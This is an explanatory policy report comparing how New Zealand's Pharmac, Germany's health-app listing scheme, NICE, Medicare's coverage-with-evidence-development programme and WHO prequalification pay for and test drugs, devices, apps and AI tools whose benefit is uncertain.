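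New Zealand does less well in comparisons with Europe. *Analysis of Medicine Prices in New Zealand and 16 European Countries* compared prices for 14 medicines, with variable results. *Comparison of Cancer Mortality and Incidence Between New Zealand and Australia* reports that a survey of 18 countries found manufacturers' prices for cancer drugs in New Zealand generally similar to Europe's. But both price comparisons used list prices, and confidential rebates may make the real prices much lower.

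Pharmac's *Looking after New Zealand's medicines and hospital medical devices* estimates that without Pharmac's work, the country would have had to spend nearly $2.5 billion on medicines in 2023, roughly twice what it actually spent. The estimate uses 2012 prices as its baseline, so it probably includes savings from some price falls that would have happened anyway as patents expired. The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, complains that nobody systematically compares Pharmac's performance with that of other countries. The evidence for Pharmac's bargaining power is strong for old drugs with several makers and much weaker for patented ones.

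### Fewer new drugs, and later

PhRMA's *OECD 20 Country Report* (2026) counts 24 modern medicines that New Zealand began funding between 2016 and 2025, against an average of 157 in 20 comparable countries. PhRMA represents American drug companies, and its count doesn't measure how much good each medicine does. The gap in cancer drugs looks smaller in the comparison with Australia. In 2016 the two countries had 89 funded cancer medicines in common, with another 35 funded only in Australia and 13 only in New Zealand. New types of diabetes drug began reaching other countries in 2005, but New Zealand got its first in 2018, at a lower price than comparable countries paid. One critic told the public broadcaster RNZ (2025) that funding a registered drug takes twice as long as in Australia, and that drugs on Pharmac's waiting list have been there for six years on average.

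Companies cause some delays themselves by launching late, or not at all, where they expect a low price. A 2005 study by the economists Patricia Danzon, Richard Wang and Liang Wang covered 85 new drugs in 25 countries. Only 28 of the drugs had reached New Zealand. Countries with lower expected prices or smaller expected markets got fewer drugs and got them later, even after the economists allowed for income. New Zealand has both low prices and a small market, so Pharmac's bargaining can explain only part of why so few of the drugs had arrived.

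A small budget also delays drugs, and recent increases give some idea of how much. In late 2022 the government gave Pharmac an extra $66 million. Pharmac's *Year in Review 2023* (2023) reports that this and an earlier increase paid for 20 new medicines and wider access to 22 others. They included treatments for inflammatory bowel disease that patients had lobbied hard for. The budget has grown by 52 percent since 2022/23. New Zealand Government's *Pharmac extends limit for cancer medicine to be funded in private hospitals* (2026) reports 50 new medicines and 98 cases of wider access since December 2023. Pharmac funded these drugs without having to give up its bargaining methods, which suggests that lack of money had been holding many of them back.

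How small the budget is depends on the measure. *Health priorities* (2025), by the economics consultancy NZIER, finds that New Zealand spends 4.9 percent of its public health and disability budget on medicines, while similar countries average 13.3 percent. Some of that gap exists because New Zealand pays less for the same medicines. Pharmac points out that Australia, which has no fixed budget, spent A$17 billion in 2022/23, when Pharmac had $1.186 billion. Australia's spending was roughly three times as much per person. The extra money went partly on more medicines and partly on higher prices, but outsiders can't work out the proportions while net prices are secret.

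The two causes are also hard to separate because waiting is part of how Pharmac bargains. A company that knows its drug may wait on the list for years has a reason to lower its price.

### When the main supplier fails

Giving one company most of the market puts patients at risk of a shortage if its factory stops. Under Pharmac's tender contract, suppliers must keep about two months' stock in New Zealand, or four months' for certain products, including paracetamol. Miro must therefore hold roughly 134 million paracetamol tablets. A supplier must tell Pharmac about a supply problem as soon as it learns of it, and within two working days must report its stock, the cause and the likely duration.

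If supply fails, the company must look for a substitute and provide it at the contract price. If it can't find one in time, Pharmac can buy from another supplier and charge the company the extra cost. The company must also cover other losses, unless the cause was unforeseeable and outside its control. Pharmac can also take away its status as main supplier.

A supplier must also pay a fixed charge of $50,000, but only if it failed to give notice or to cooperate in limiting the problem. The charge is about 1 percent of a year's paracetamol sales at the new price, too little to worry a large company, but it does give suppliers a reason to report trouble early. The bill for substitutes could be much larger, though Pharmac may struggle to collect it from a company in financial difficulty. Pharmac can ask for a third-party guarantee, but only up to $100,000 per product.

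These terms shift the cost of a shortage to the supplier but may not prevent one. In June 2026 problems at a factory left New Zealand with very little candesartan, a blood-pressure drug. From July pharmacists could dispense only a month's supply at a time, according to a *Pharmac Update* (2026) for prescribers. Pharmac looked for other brands, but some needed new labels before they could be distributed, according to a second *Pharmac Update* (2026). This one case does not show that New Zealand has more shortages than countries with several suppliers.

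Suppliers can also leave. After a contract ends, a company may ask for a higher price, and if Pharmac won't pay it, the company can withdraw the product with six months' notice. A losing bidder has little reason to stay for the remaining 5 percent of the market, so the next tender could have fewer competitors. The 68 price rises are consistent with reduced competition but do not prove it.

### Medical devices

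Pharmac has been trying to do the same for hospital equipment for more than a decade. It first included a hospital device, empty infusion bags, in the annual tender in 2014/15, and has since negotiated national contracts for many items. Pharmac (2023) told suppliers that they would in future need to be on its devices list to sell to public hospitals. But Health New Zealand, which runs the hospitals, does not have to use the national contracts. Pharmac's devices director, Catherine Epps, told eHealthNews.nz only that it would "generally prefer" contracted products over time.

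The savings so far look modest. A 2026 agreement gives Medtronic 65 percent of the public hospital market for heart stents and saves an estimated $1.2 million a year, according to Scoop's *Public Hospitals To Save Millions On Drug-Eluting Stents*. Hospitals use about 10,000 stents a year, so the saving is about $120 per stent. A device company that can sell to hospitals without a national contract has less to lose by turning one down.

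### Pressure to raise the budget

Pharmac's budget is fixed only until ministers change it, and companies and patients know this. Lobbying led an earlier government to override Pharmac and fund the breast-cancer drug Herceptin. Before the 2023 election, the politicians now in government promised to fund 13 cancer drugs. Their 2024 budget did not fund them, and they kept the promise only after a public backlash, RNZ reported. Such a promise weakens Pharmac's bargaining position because the makers learn that the government is committed to buying their drugs, which Pharmac normally hides by keeping its ranking secret.

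Pharmac is also changing. Pharmac (2026) reports that, after external reviews of its workplace culture and its dealings with consumers, it ran a 12-month reform programme with a working group of patients, and that its board agreed a new strategy in May 2026. The responsible minister, David Seymour, wants targets for assessment times, faster publication of decisions and more attention to costs outside the health system. In New Zealand Government's *Minister sets 2026 expectations for Pharmac; continue upward trajectory* (2026), he tells Pharmac to stay within its fixed budget, but also praises it for becoming an agency that "advocates for further funding". Patients may get more medicines as a result, but companies may also conclude that the budget will grow if they hold out.

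For now, drug companies have good reason to believe Pharmac when it refuses to pay more, since it would have to give up another drug to do so. A fixed budget helps a buyer most in disputes over price. It helps less when the buyer is holding out for safety tests, because the untested product may be cheap.

When Pharmac refuses to fund a very expensive drug, most patients who need it go without it until Pharmac and the company agree. In *Competing for public funding of medicines to treat rare disorders*, Crausaz (2015), writing as Pharmac's chief executive, discussed campaigns for drugs that can cost more than $500,000 per patient a year, which hardly anyone could pay privately.

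## Germany: health apps paid for on condition of proof

Germany's statutory health insurers, which cover most of the population, can't leave health apps on a waiting list for years, as Pharmac can with drugs. Under a 2019 law, they must pay for any app on an official list if a doctor or psychotherapist prescribes it. Patients with a suitable diagnosis can also ask their insurer for it directly. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) runs the list and can admit an app for a trial period before the maker has proved that it helps patients.

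Germans call a listed app a DiGA, the German abbreviation for "digital health application". The apps treat conditions such as depression, back pain, tinnitus and obesity, usually in 90-day courses. Patients had activated them 1.6 million times by the end of 2025, at a cost of about €400 million, according to the insurers' national association in its annual report to parliament (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026). Use grew by 63 percent in 2025, and one obesity app accounted for 44 percent of that year's use. The trial listing is a form of conditional coverage, like England's Cancer Drugs Fund, but an app's maker can change the product while insurers are paying for it.

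### From application to proof

BfArM has three months to decide on an application. It checks data protection, usability and technical quality. For safety and basic function, it relies largely on the CE mark that the app already needs as a medical device under EU law. The maker must also show a positive effect on care. This can be a medical benefit, such as milder symptoms, or an improvement in care that matters to patients, such as help following a treatment correctly.

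An app with proof of such an effect goes on the list permanently, and one without it can go on provisionally. BVMed, a trade association for medical technology, explains in *„Fast-Track-Verfahren“ Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026) that makers need plausible data on the benefit and an evaluation plan even for a provisional listing. The plan should include the protocol of the planned study. The maker then has 12 months to deliver the proof, and BfArM can extend this deadline to 24 months. Apps in a higher risk class, IIb, need proof from the start.

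The rules allow studies that use data from routine care, but the makers of all permanently listed apps have submitted randomised controlled trials, according to the *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from SVDGV, the app makers' own association. Even these trials leave some doubt, because patients usually know whether they received the app, and this can affect how they describe their symptoms.

By the end of 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps, most of them provisionally at first. The prices below are averages, mostly for 90 days' use.

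| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps | Maker's price | Negotiated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 | €564 | €228 |
| Permanent after a trial | 34 | €539 | €227 |
| Still on trial | 10 | €603 | None yet |
| Removed | 16 | €500 | Normally €0 from month 13 |

Of the 50 apps whose trials had ended, 16 had left the list without proving a benefit, seven of them in 2025. About one in five of the 34 that succeeded had their listings narrowed. NICE, by contrast, recommends nearly every drug that leaves the Cancer Drugs Fund. Refusal is probably easier in Germany because the legal default is for BfArM to remove an app if its benefit has not been proved in time. Removing an app also interrupts few treatments, since a course lasts only about three months.

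But trials last 20 months on average, and BfArM can't always end them on time. It listed sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later because it saw no proof of benefit. The maker went to court, and an interim order put the app back on the list at its original price of €690. Insolvency proceedings against the maker began in February 2025. BfArM removed the app again in January 2026, after a higher court's ruling. By then, insurers had paid for the app for more than three years, and they will probably lose over €10 million in refunds.

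### Two prices

For the first 12 months after listing, the maker sets the price, whether or not it has proof. The maker and the GKV-Spitzenverband negotiate the price that applies from month 13, and an arbitration board sets it if they can't agree. Negotiations can't start until the trial is over, so during a long trial insurers keep paying the maker's price, and the maker owes them the difference afterwards. The maker always keeps the first year's payments, but if BfArM removes the app, the maker normally has to refund everything it received after that year.

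Suppose an app costs €550 at first. Patients activate it 1,000 times in the first year and another 1,000 times in the eight months before the trial ends, so insurers pay €1.1 million. If the app passes and the maker and insurers agree on a price of €230, the maker refunds €320,000. If it fails, the maker refunds €550,000. In both cases the maker keeps the first year's €550,000.

Negotiation cuts prices sharply. The 40 prices in force at the end of 2025 averaged €227, 59 percent less than the €552 the same makers had charged before. All 40 were between €185 and €260, although the makers had originally asked for between €204 and €2,077. The price of the app elevida fell from €744 to €243, and that of deprexis from €298 to €228.

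Such a narrow range suggests that the negotiators have settled on a going rate for health apps and pay little attention to how much good each app does. If so, a maker has a strong reason to produce enough evidence for a permanent listing but little reason to produce more. Under NICE's method, despite the disputes over its modelling, a drug that adds more QALYs would earn a higher price.

### Who pays for the trial?

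The insurers complain that they are funding start-ups with patients' contributions. GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that they paid €119 million above the average negotiated price while apps were in their first two years on the list. Makers may keep €56 million of this, because it relates to the first year, and owe the other €63 million back. But some makers may be unable to pay refunds. Nine had declared themselves insolvent by the end of 2025, and more than €25 million in refunds for removed apps is at risk.

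The makers dispute the claim that they can charge whatever they like, arguing that price ceilings apply from an app's first day on the list and that the insurers negotiated and accepted them (SVDGV 2025). This is correct, but the ceilings are loose. The two sides calculate them from the makers' own prices and leave out the negotiated ones. A ceiling also generally binds an app only if patients use it at least 2,000 times in its first year. For mental-health apps, the ceiling from April to September 2026 was €599.40, more than two and a half times the average negotiated price. The makers of two listed apps, somnovia and attexis, had set their prices exactly at this ceiling.

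An app can get an exemption from the price ceilings if its main function relies on AI or if it is for a rare disease. SVDGV defends this as support for innovation and counts only seven exemptions since 2020. Exempting AI apps is an odd choice for a buyer concerned about safety, because AI software is often harder to test and more likely to change.

A stronger argument for the makers is that a small company may need revenue from its app to pay for the trial that proves the app works. Some of the €56 million presumably did pay for trials. But companies that already have proof are just as free to set the first-year price. Popular apps also earn far more from this freedom than obscure ones, whatever their trials cost. A research grant would be a cheaper way to get this evidence.

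The insurers want negotiated prices to apply from the first day and provisional listing to end. The AOK group of insurers repeated both demands in August 2026 (AOK-Bundesverband, *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, 2026). It also called for patients to test an app for at least 14 days and to pay part of the cost. The psychotherapists' national chamber also wants to end provisional listing (BPtK, *Gesetz zur Stabilisierung der Beitragssätze in der gesetzlichen Krankenversicherung*, 2026). The case for changing the price rule is strong. Patients would lose more if provisional listing ended, since 34 of the 48 permanent apps reached the list that way, though some of their makers might have found other money for a trial.

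So far the makers have kept their first-year pricing. In July 2026 parliament passed a law to contain health spending, but in late August Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ruf nach neuen Regeln für Finanzierung digitaler Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026) still described the pricing rule as current. In October parliament held an expert hearing on a separate digital health bill that would amend the law on apps.

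### Measuring results in ordinary use

A trial can show that one version of an app worked for the people in the study. A 2024 law requires makers to measure every listed app's results in ordinary use, to find out what happens after the trial. From 2026, the law also requires at least 20 percent of the negotiated price to depend on the app's success, according to VDGH's *Ausgestaltung der DiGA-Verordnung* (2026). At the average price of €227, that is about €45.

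The detailed rules took effect on 1 February 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026). Makers must report how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. BfArM will publish the main results, and insurers will see them when they negotiate prices. But makers need not send data until 15 April 2027, more than 15 months after the price rule began. In its draft of the rules, the health ministry left insurers and makers to decide how the results should affect the price (Bundesgesundheitsministerium, 2025). As of December 2026, German law therefore links prices to outcomes, but the official data needed to do this is not yet available.

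Insurers and makers both oppose the new duty, though they rarely agree about apps. The insurers' association, GKV-Spitzenverband, considers it disproportionate bureaucracy that will produce no useful knowledge, and adds that the two sides could already agree on success-linked prices. Several industry associations made a similar complaint in vfa's *Neue DiGA-Verordnung sorgt für mehr Bürokratie statt für bessere Versorgung* (2026). The diagnostics industry's association, VDGH, objects that patients take part voluntarily, which distorts the data. People who gave up on an app after a week are probably the least likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. One maker, GAIA, wants a different measure that focuses on outcomes.

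The lack of a comparison group is at least as serious a problem. Many people with depression or back pain feel better after three months without any treatment, so an improvement in their answers is weak evidence that the app works. Usage figures are more reliable, but a maker can raise them by sending more reminders. The data may be more useful as a warning of problems. If patients' ratings of an app fell sharply after an update, BfArM would have a reason to investigate, even if it could not tell how much the app had helped before.

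### When the software changes

Makers must notify BfArM of substantial changes to a listed app. Broadly, a change is substantial if it could affect whether the app still meets the listing requirements or whether the evidence of benefit still applies. This includes a change in the group of patients, such as extending a depression app to people with anxiety. BfArM then decides whether to amend the listing or remove the app. The ministry's 2025 draft was also meant to simplify these notices and take account of the EU's AI Act.

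The app's maker is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, so the system depends partly on self-attestation. This is reasonable for changes that the maker plans and understands. It works less well for an app that runs on another company's language model. That company may update the model while the app's own code stays the same, and the app maker would have to run new tests to find out whether patients were getting different advice. Without those tests, it may honestly believe it has nothing to report.

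### Advanced AI in the British NHS

Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) at the University of Sheffield examined this problem for NICE in *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*. NICE is not bound by their conclusions. The paper uses "frontier AI" in an unusual sense, to mean AI whose effects depend heavily on how a health service sets it up and which keeps changing after installation. It need not be large or new.

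Their example is an assistant inside a patient-record system that drafts clinical notes and finds information. Its effects depend on which records it can read, whether a clinician must approve what it writes, and whether it can trigger further steps in a patient's care. The supplier can update it remotely, so it may behave differently a few months later under the same name.

Hill and colleagues think a standard assessment goes wrong for AI assistants at its first step, defining the treatment. A committee can tell from a drug's name and dose what patients will get, but a supplier's general description of an AI assistant leaves out most of the settings that matter. Any update can also make the evidence out of date. NICE could review its guidance every three years, say, and still miss a change when it happens. Hill and colleagues stress that NICE has long dealt with uncertain evidence and changing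 medical practice. The new difficulty is that the product itself changes often, sometimes without a new version number.

Results from one hospital may not hold in another either, because performance depends on the quality of local data, the computer systems, and the staff and their training. Suppose two hospitals use the same version of the assistant. Doctors in the first correct each draft note before signing it, while doctors in the second are short of time and sign most drafts unread. More errors will reach patients' records in the second hospital, but the supplier would have no change to report under a rule like Germany's.

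For this reason, Hill and colleagues recommend assessing the staff and the AI together. LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026) describes two findings that support this recommendation, neither of which a test of the software's accuracy would have revealed. In one study, doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became measurably worse at finding problems without it. In a randomised trial, clinicians still relied too much on AI output after completing a course on using it.

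The economic assessment is also difficult. An AI assistant often moves tasks between people, so it is hard to say which existing practice the committee should compare it with. Saving each doctor ten minutes may not save the hospital any money, and the hospital has to keep paying for monitoring and security. An economic model that uses costs and results from a single point in time can therefore overstate a product's value for money.

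Hill and colleagues propose that NICE tie each recommendation to a particular version, set-up and use, and state in advance which changes would trigger a review. Suppliers would submit a plan for testing and announcing updates. If a product changes often, NICE could recommend it conditionally, with criteria for stopping. NICE would therefore decide much of what counts as a substantial change before the product went into use, whereas a German maker decides case by case.

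Hill and colleagues rate version-specific guidance as moderately feasible, after a pilot. They put change plans in the least feasible group, along with requiring suppliers to specify exactly what system they are selling. But version-specific guidance depends on that requirement, because NICE can hardly tie its guidance to a version and set-up that nobody has specified.

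## United States: Medicare payment for devices and drugs still under study

Medicare, the public insurer for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, also pays for certain products whose benefit is still in doubt. Under a policy called coverage with evidence development, it pays only if the patient joins an approved clinical study or the hospital enters the patient in an approved registry, a database of people who receive the treatment. Medicare sets no deadline for proving a benefit, unlike German law, which gives app makers at most two years. Some of Medicare's requirements have lasted more than 15 years.

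### The legal basis and the steps

By law, with a few exceptions, Medicare can pay only for care that is "reasonable and necessary" to diagnose or treat illness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug or device is safe and effective for the use on its label. The trials behind an FDA approval may include few people who are very old or have several illnesses, so Medicare can still doubt that its own patients will benefit.

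The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, handles devices and drugs still under study through an exception for research. The text of the exception forbids Medicare to pay for items in certain federally supported research if they are "not reasonable and necessary" for that research, and CMS reads this as permission to pay for items that are. According to CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024), AHRQ, a separate federal agency for health research, supports the studies and reviews each decision. In a report published by the law firm King & Spalding (2023), a patient group argues that the policy is unlawful, but CMS has relied on the exception since 2006.

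Anyone can ask CMS for a national coverage decision, and CMS can also start one itself. It generally publishes a proposal within six months of opening a review, takes comments for 30 days and decides within another 60 days. If the product looks promising but the evidence is too thin, CMS specifies the questions that studies must answer, and sponsors then submit studies for approval. The study requirement ends only when CMS reopens the decision and removes it. CMS makes only about eight national decisions of any kind a year (Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues, 2022, *Coverage With Evidence Development: Where Are We Now?*), and regional contractors decide most other coverage questions.

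### Heart valves replaced by catheter

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. More than 12 percent of Medicare patients aged 65 and over have it, according to CMS figures in Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait* (2026). Surgeons used to replace the valve by opening the chest. In 2011 the FDA approved a valve that doctors can insert through an artery, at first only for patients too ill or frail for surgery.

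Medicare began paying for the catheter procedure in 2012, under conditions it revised in 2019. Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR* lists conditions including minimum procedure numbers for hospitals and their heart teams, and participation in an audited national registry. Under the 2019 rule, a hospital with an established programme had to replace at least 50 aortic valves a year, at least 20 of them by catheter. A cardiologist and a surgeon had to carry out each procedure together.

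CMS has approved one registry, run by the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS). Hospitals must enter every patient. They record deaths, strokes, kidney injuries, repeat procedures and quality of life, and follow each patient for at least a year. They also pay the registry's fees and the staff who enter the data.

The duty to report therefore falls on the manufacturer's customers. This makes it easy to enforce, because a hospital that doesn't report on its patients can't properly bill Medicare for them. It also gives the valve makers a lot of data on their products, mostly at the hospitals' expense.

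The registry has produced findings that doctors can use. In 2013 the FDA used its data when approving new routes for inserting the first valve in patients whose leg arteries were unsuitable. In October 2026 researchers reported that the overall stroke rate after the procedure had stopped falling (Walter, *Strokes after TAVR remain a problem*). They found more strokes in hospital among patients who received self-expanding valves, one of the main designs. Doctors choose a design partly according to the patient's anatomy, so the valve may not be the cause. Still, researchers can use a registry that includes every brand to raise such a question, which the maker of a self-expanding valve has little reason to ask.

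The registry's influence on Medicare's own decisions is harder to see. In comments on the 2019 revision, the Alliance for Aging Research (2019), a patient group, argued that the registry and numerous randomised trials had already shown that patients with symptoms benefit. CMS kept the requirement for another seven years. It reopened the matter after a July 2025 request from Edwards Lifesciences, the leading maker. Three months before that request, the FDA had approved an Edwards valve for patients without symptoms, based on a 901-patient trial in which early replacement worked better than waiting.

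CMS opened its review in December 2025 and decided in September 2026. According to Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026), it ended the evidence requirement for patients with symptoms and began covering patients without symptoms, though it still requires studies for the second group. The wider coverage resulted from a manufacturer's trial, and the review began when the manufacturer stood to gain a new market.

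The draft decision in June had loosened the rules more than many doctors wanted. According to *Proposed TAVR NCD Released* (2026) from SCAI, the society for cardiologists who do catheter procedures, it removed the minimum volumes for hospitals and allowed a single operator. It also no longer explicitly required hospitals to take part in a registry. In a joint comment, ACC, SCAI and STS (2026) asked CMS to keep the registry mandatory. ACC and STS run the registry, so they have an interest in keeping it mandatory, but many of the doctors who have to supply the data agree with them. In a survey of 267 cardiologists reported in SCAI's *An Update on the TAVR National Coverage Determination Review* (2026), 68 percent wanted to keep registry reporting, although 59 percent opposed evidence requirements for new uses of the valves.

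### Implantable defibrillators

Hospitals were less committed to the defibrillator registry. An implantable defibrillator shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. In 2005 Medicare extended coverage to people at high risk of such an episode who had never had one, provided that hospitals reported each implant to a national registry.

Zeitler and colleagues regard the registry as a partial success. CMS had asked specific questions, and the few manufacturers had a strong commercial reason to help answer them. But hospitals never made data entry part of their normal work, so it remained a heavy burden for more than 12 years. When Medicare dropped the requirement in 2018, hospitals had a strong reason to leave the registry.

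People also disagreed about how useful the data were. The registry mainly recorded the patient's condition, the operation and the hospital stay. In 2011 researchers used it to show that more than a fifth of implants fell outside the guidelines, which gave Medicare important information about how hospitals chose patients. But to learn how often a defibrillator later saved someone's life, researchers had to link the registry to other records or follow patients separately.

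### Antibodies for Alzheimer's disease

Medicare's most controversial requirement concerns drugs that clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2021 the FDA gave one of these drugs, Biogen's aducanumab, accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid. The FDA can grant this type of approval based on a laboratory or imaging result that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. CMS wanted evidence that patients kept their memory and independence for longer.

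On 7 April 2022 CMS set two levels of evidence for a whole class of Alzheimer's drugs, including those still in development. According to Citeline's *Medicare Alzheimer’s Decision Varies Evidence Mandate For Accelerated vs. Traditional Approvals*, Medicare would pay for a drug with accelerated approval only if the patient was in a randomised trial. It would accept less demanding studies once a drug had traditional approval, which requires firmer evidence.

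Medicare could only refuse to pay for aducanumab, which is a weak threat in Garcia Mariñoso and colleagues' terms. But because Alzheimer's mostly affects people old enough for Medicare, and few patients could afford the drug themselves, this was nearly enough to eliminate its market. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

Patient groups objected that Medicare was second-guessing the FDA. In December 2022, the Alzheimer's Association (2022) formally asked CMS to remove the requirement for every FDA-approved drug in the class. CMS (2023) refused two months later because the evidence did not yet meet its criteria for reopening the decision.

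The dispute eased when a second drug, lecanemab, which had modestly slowed patients' decline in a randomised trial, neared traditional approval. CMS announced in June 2023 that it would cover such drugs if the patient's doctor took part in a registry, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS announces new details on plan to cover new Alzheimer’s drugs* (2023). Pink Sheet's *Leqembi Coverage Expansion* reports that the head of CMS assured Congress the registry would not be too burdensome, but that lecanemab's makers, Eisai and Biogen, still hoped to have it removed.

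A light registry makes it easier for patients to get the drug, but it can't show whether the drug works because, like Germany's data on app users, it has no comparison group. Suppose treated patients fall from 22 to 19 points on a memory test over a year. The drug is helping if similar untreated patients would have fallen to 17, but not if they would also have fallen to 19. The registry records only the treated patients' scores. It is better suited to counting harms, such as the brain swelling and bleeding that these drugs can cause.

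The requirement was still in place in mid-2026, more than four years after the decision, according to CMS's *Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid for the Treatment of Alzheimer’s Disease (AD)* page.

### How many requirements end

Zeitler and colleagues found 27 decisions with evidence requirements between 2005 and 2022. In four of them, or 15 percent, CMS judged the evidence adequate after 4 to 12 years and kept national coverage. In two others, artificial hearts and home oxygen for cluster headaches, it withdrew the national decision after 13 and 10 years, respectively, and left coverage to its regional contractors. The other 21 requirements were still in force.

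CMS's 2024 guidance also counts 27 decisions, but only three that ended in national coverage. USC Schaeffer Center's *How Medicare's Evidence Requirements Create Barriers to Equitable Healthcare Access* lists the same three and adds amyloid brain scans as a fourth retired requirement. CMS ended that requirement in October 2023, after a decade of research and more than 30 published papers, but left coverage to the contractors. A white paper from the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen calls the policy "a black hole for many products and services". That description is too harsh for the valve registry but fits some of the others.

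Janda, Moneer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Derived From Medicare’s Coverage With Evidence Development Program*, followed up the 116 studies that CMS had approved. This was their status in July 2023:

| Status | Studies | With at least one published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32 | 21 |
| Running, no longer recruiting | 26 | 17 |
| Recruiting | 26 | 9 |
| Stopped early | 14 | 4 |
| Unknown | 16 | 2 |
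| Suspended or not yet recruiting | 2 | 0 |

A third of the completed studies had not produced a paper, but the programme as a whole had produced 556 papers, and clinical guidelines cited many of them. Cardiology accounted for 82 percent of the papers, and only eight of the 23 registries had published anything. Janda and colleagues add that some of this research might have happened without Medicare's requirement.

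Payers in similar European schemes usually reach a decision, but they nearly always decide to continue coverage. *Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe* (Federici et al., 2021) found that payers had confirmed or extended coverage in 22 of 24 cases. England's managed access has a similar record.

### Why they last so long

A requirement with no end date continues until someone acts to end it. CMS now accepts that requirements should not last indefinitely, but its guidance sets no maximum length and does not bind the agency. Keeping an old requirement also costs CMS very little, because hospitals bear most of the expense.

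Manufacturers may not want a final decision either. While a requirement lasts, a company can sell to Medicare patients at the participating hospitals, and a review might end even those sales. The maker of the artificial heart asked CMS to reconsider and ended up with no national coverage. Zeitler and colleagues think such fears discourage companies from paying for studies, especially when nobody has told them what result would count as success.

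In four decisions from 2005 and 2006, CMS did not specify a question for the research to answer. Later decisions were clearer, but that did not ensure that anyone would fund the research. In 2011, Medicare agreed to cover home oxygen for cluster headaches in approved studies. Oxygen is cheap and no company stood to gain much from a trial, so nobody proposed one. For ten years, Medicare patients with cluster headaches could not use the coverage. Three other treatments, including the Alzheimer's antibodies, also had no approved study when Zeitler and colleagues counted.

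Even a well-run registry can keep treatments from some patients, because small hospitals may lack the staff to take part. The USC Schaeffer Center found that rural patients made up 16.3 percent of discharges at hospitals in Medicare's registries and 25.4 percent at other hospitals. Part of that gap would exist without the registries, since complex heart procedures are usually done in large urban hospitals. The gap also means that the registries contain too few rural patients to represent Medicare's population well.

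### What makes the evidence useful

The Netherlands has dealt with several of these problems in advance. Federici and colleagues describe agreements that all parties sign before a scheme begins. The agreements state how effective a device must prove to be to win permanent coverage, and how to withdraw it if it falls short or if the data are too poor to tell. The company therefore knows what it has to prove, and doctors know that payment may stop.

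Under CMS's 2024 guidance, sponsors should now agree on a threshold for success with CMS and AHRQ, follow a schedule of milestones and report results within 12 months of completing the main data collection. But nobody has to sponsor a study, and the guidance sets no penalty for a company that sells a product without helping to study it. Medicare could put more pressure on manufacturers by making part of the payment depend on timely results, but the payment goes to the hospital, which would then need a way to recover any withheld money from the manufacturer.

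The study design also has to suit the question. A registry can reveal rare harms, hospitals with poor results and differences between brands. But a buyer that settles for a registry because it is easier may collect thousands of forms without learning whether the treatment works.

Some critics would abolish the programme. *Medicare Coverage Of Medical Technologies In A New Era* (Tunis, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping it, with more efficient studies and better data systems. That seems better when the alternative is no coverage, as long as somebody is willing to fund the study. For some devices, Medicare is also trying to get its evidence earlier. Under a pathway announced in 2026, CMS and the FDA will work with manufacturers during development so that the same research can serve both agencies (Fierce Healthcare, *CMS, FDA announce new program to speed up Medicare coverage*).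 A manufacturer has most reason to cooperate at that stage, because it can't yet sell the product.

Early evidence would be even more valuable to a buyer of AI. The quickest of the four requirements that ended with national coverage took four years, and an AI developer would probably replace its model several times in that period.

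## WHO prequalification and the aid agencies that buy by it

The FDA has usually judged the safety of a drug or device before Medicare decides whether to pay for it. Many poorer countries have no regulator that can do this reliably. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Prequalification of health products* (2026), 70 percent of countries have inadequate or weak oversight of medicines and vaccines. Aid agencies buy billions of dollars' worth of health products for such countries every year, so they need someone to check the quality.

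WHO began assessing vaccines for UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, in 1987. It added medicines in 2001, in response to the HIV epidemic, and diagnostic tests in 2010. Products that pass go on a public "prequalified" list, which now has more than 1,700 entries.

WHO's list of prequalified products matters because large buyers use it, even though WHO is not a regulator and can't stop anyone from selling a product. These buyers include UNICEF; Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries; and the Global Fund, which gives grants against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in about 140 countries. *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries* describes medicine prequalification as a "surrogate" for regulatory approval, and African regulators have also relied on it.

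### From dossier to delisting

A medicine's maker starts by submitting a dossier. For a generic, a copy of an existing drug, the main clinical evidence is usually a bioequivalence study. Volunteers take the copy and the original, and researchers compare how much of the drug reaches the blood. If the levels match closely, the copy should work as well as the original, and the maker does not have to repeat the original's large trials.

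Experts review the dossier and inspectors visit the factory. Most makers pay a contract laboratory to run the bioequivalence study, so WHO also inspects those laboratories and verifies the data from the study in the dossier.

For vaccines, WHO relies more on other regulators. Under a draft of its revised vaccine procedure, published in June (WHO, 2026), WHO will consider a vaccine only if a regulator that meets WHO's standards has licensed it and continues to oversee it. WHO therefore makes up for weak regulators in countries that receive vaccines, but not in countries that produce them.

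Once a vaccine is listed, its maker must report serious adverse events and quality complaints within 15 days and submit a report every year. It also needs WHO's approval before making certain changes to the product or how it is made. WHO's guidance specifies these types of change, whereas a German app maker decides for itself whether a change is substantial. At least once a year, WHO chooses three to five batches and has contract laboratories test samples from them. WHO also reinspects vaccine factories, typically every three years.

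Under its *Guidelines on the requalification of prequalified dossiers* (2010), WHO re-evaluates prequalified medicines at least every five years and removes the products of makers that do not take part from its prequalified list. In 2025 WHO carried out 186 inspections across all product types, requalified 75 medicines and reviewed more than 500 changes to medicines and their ingredients, according to its *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026).

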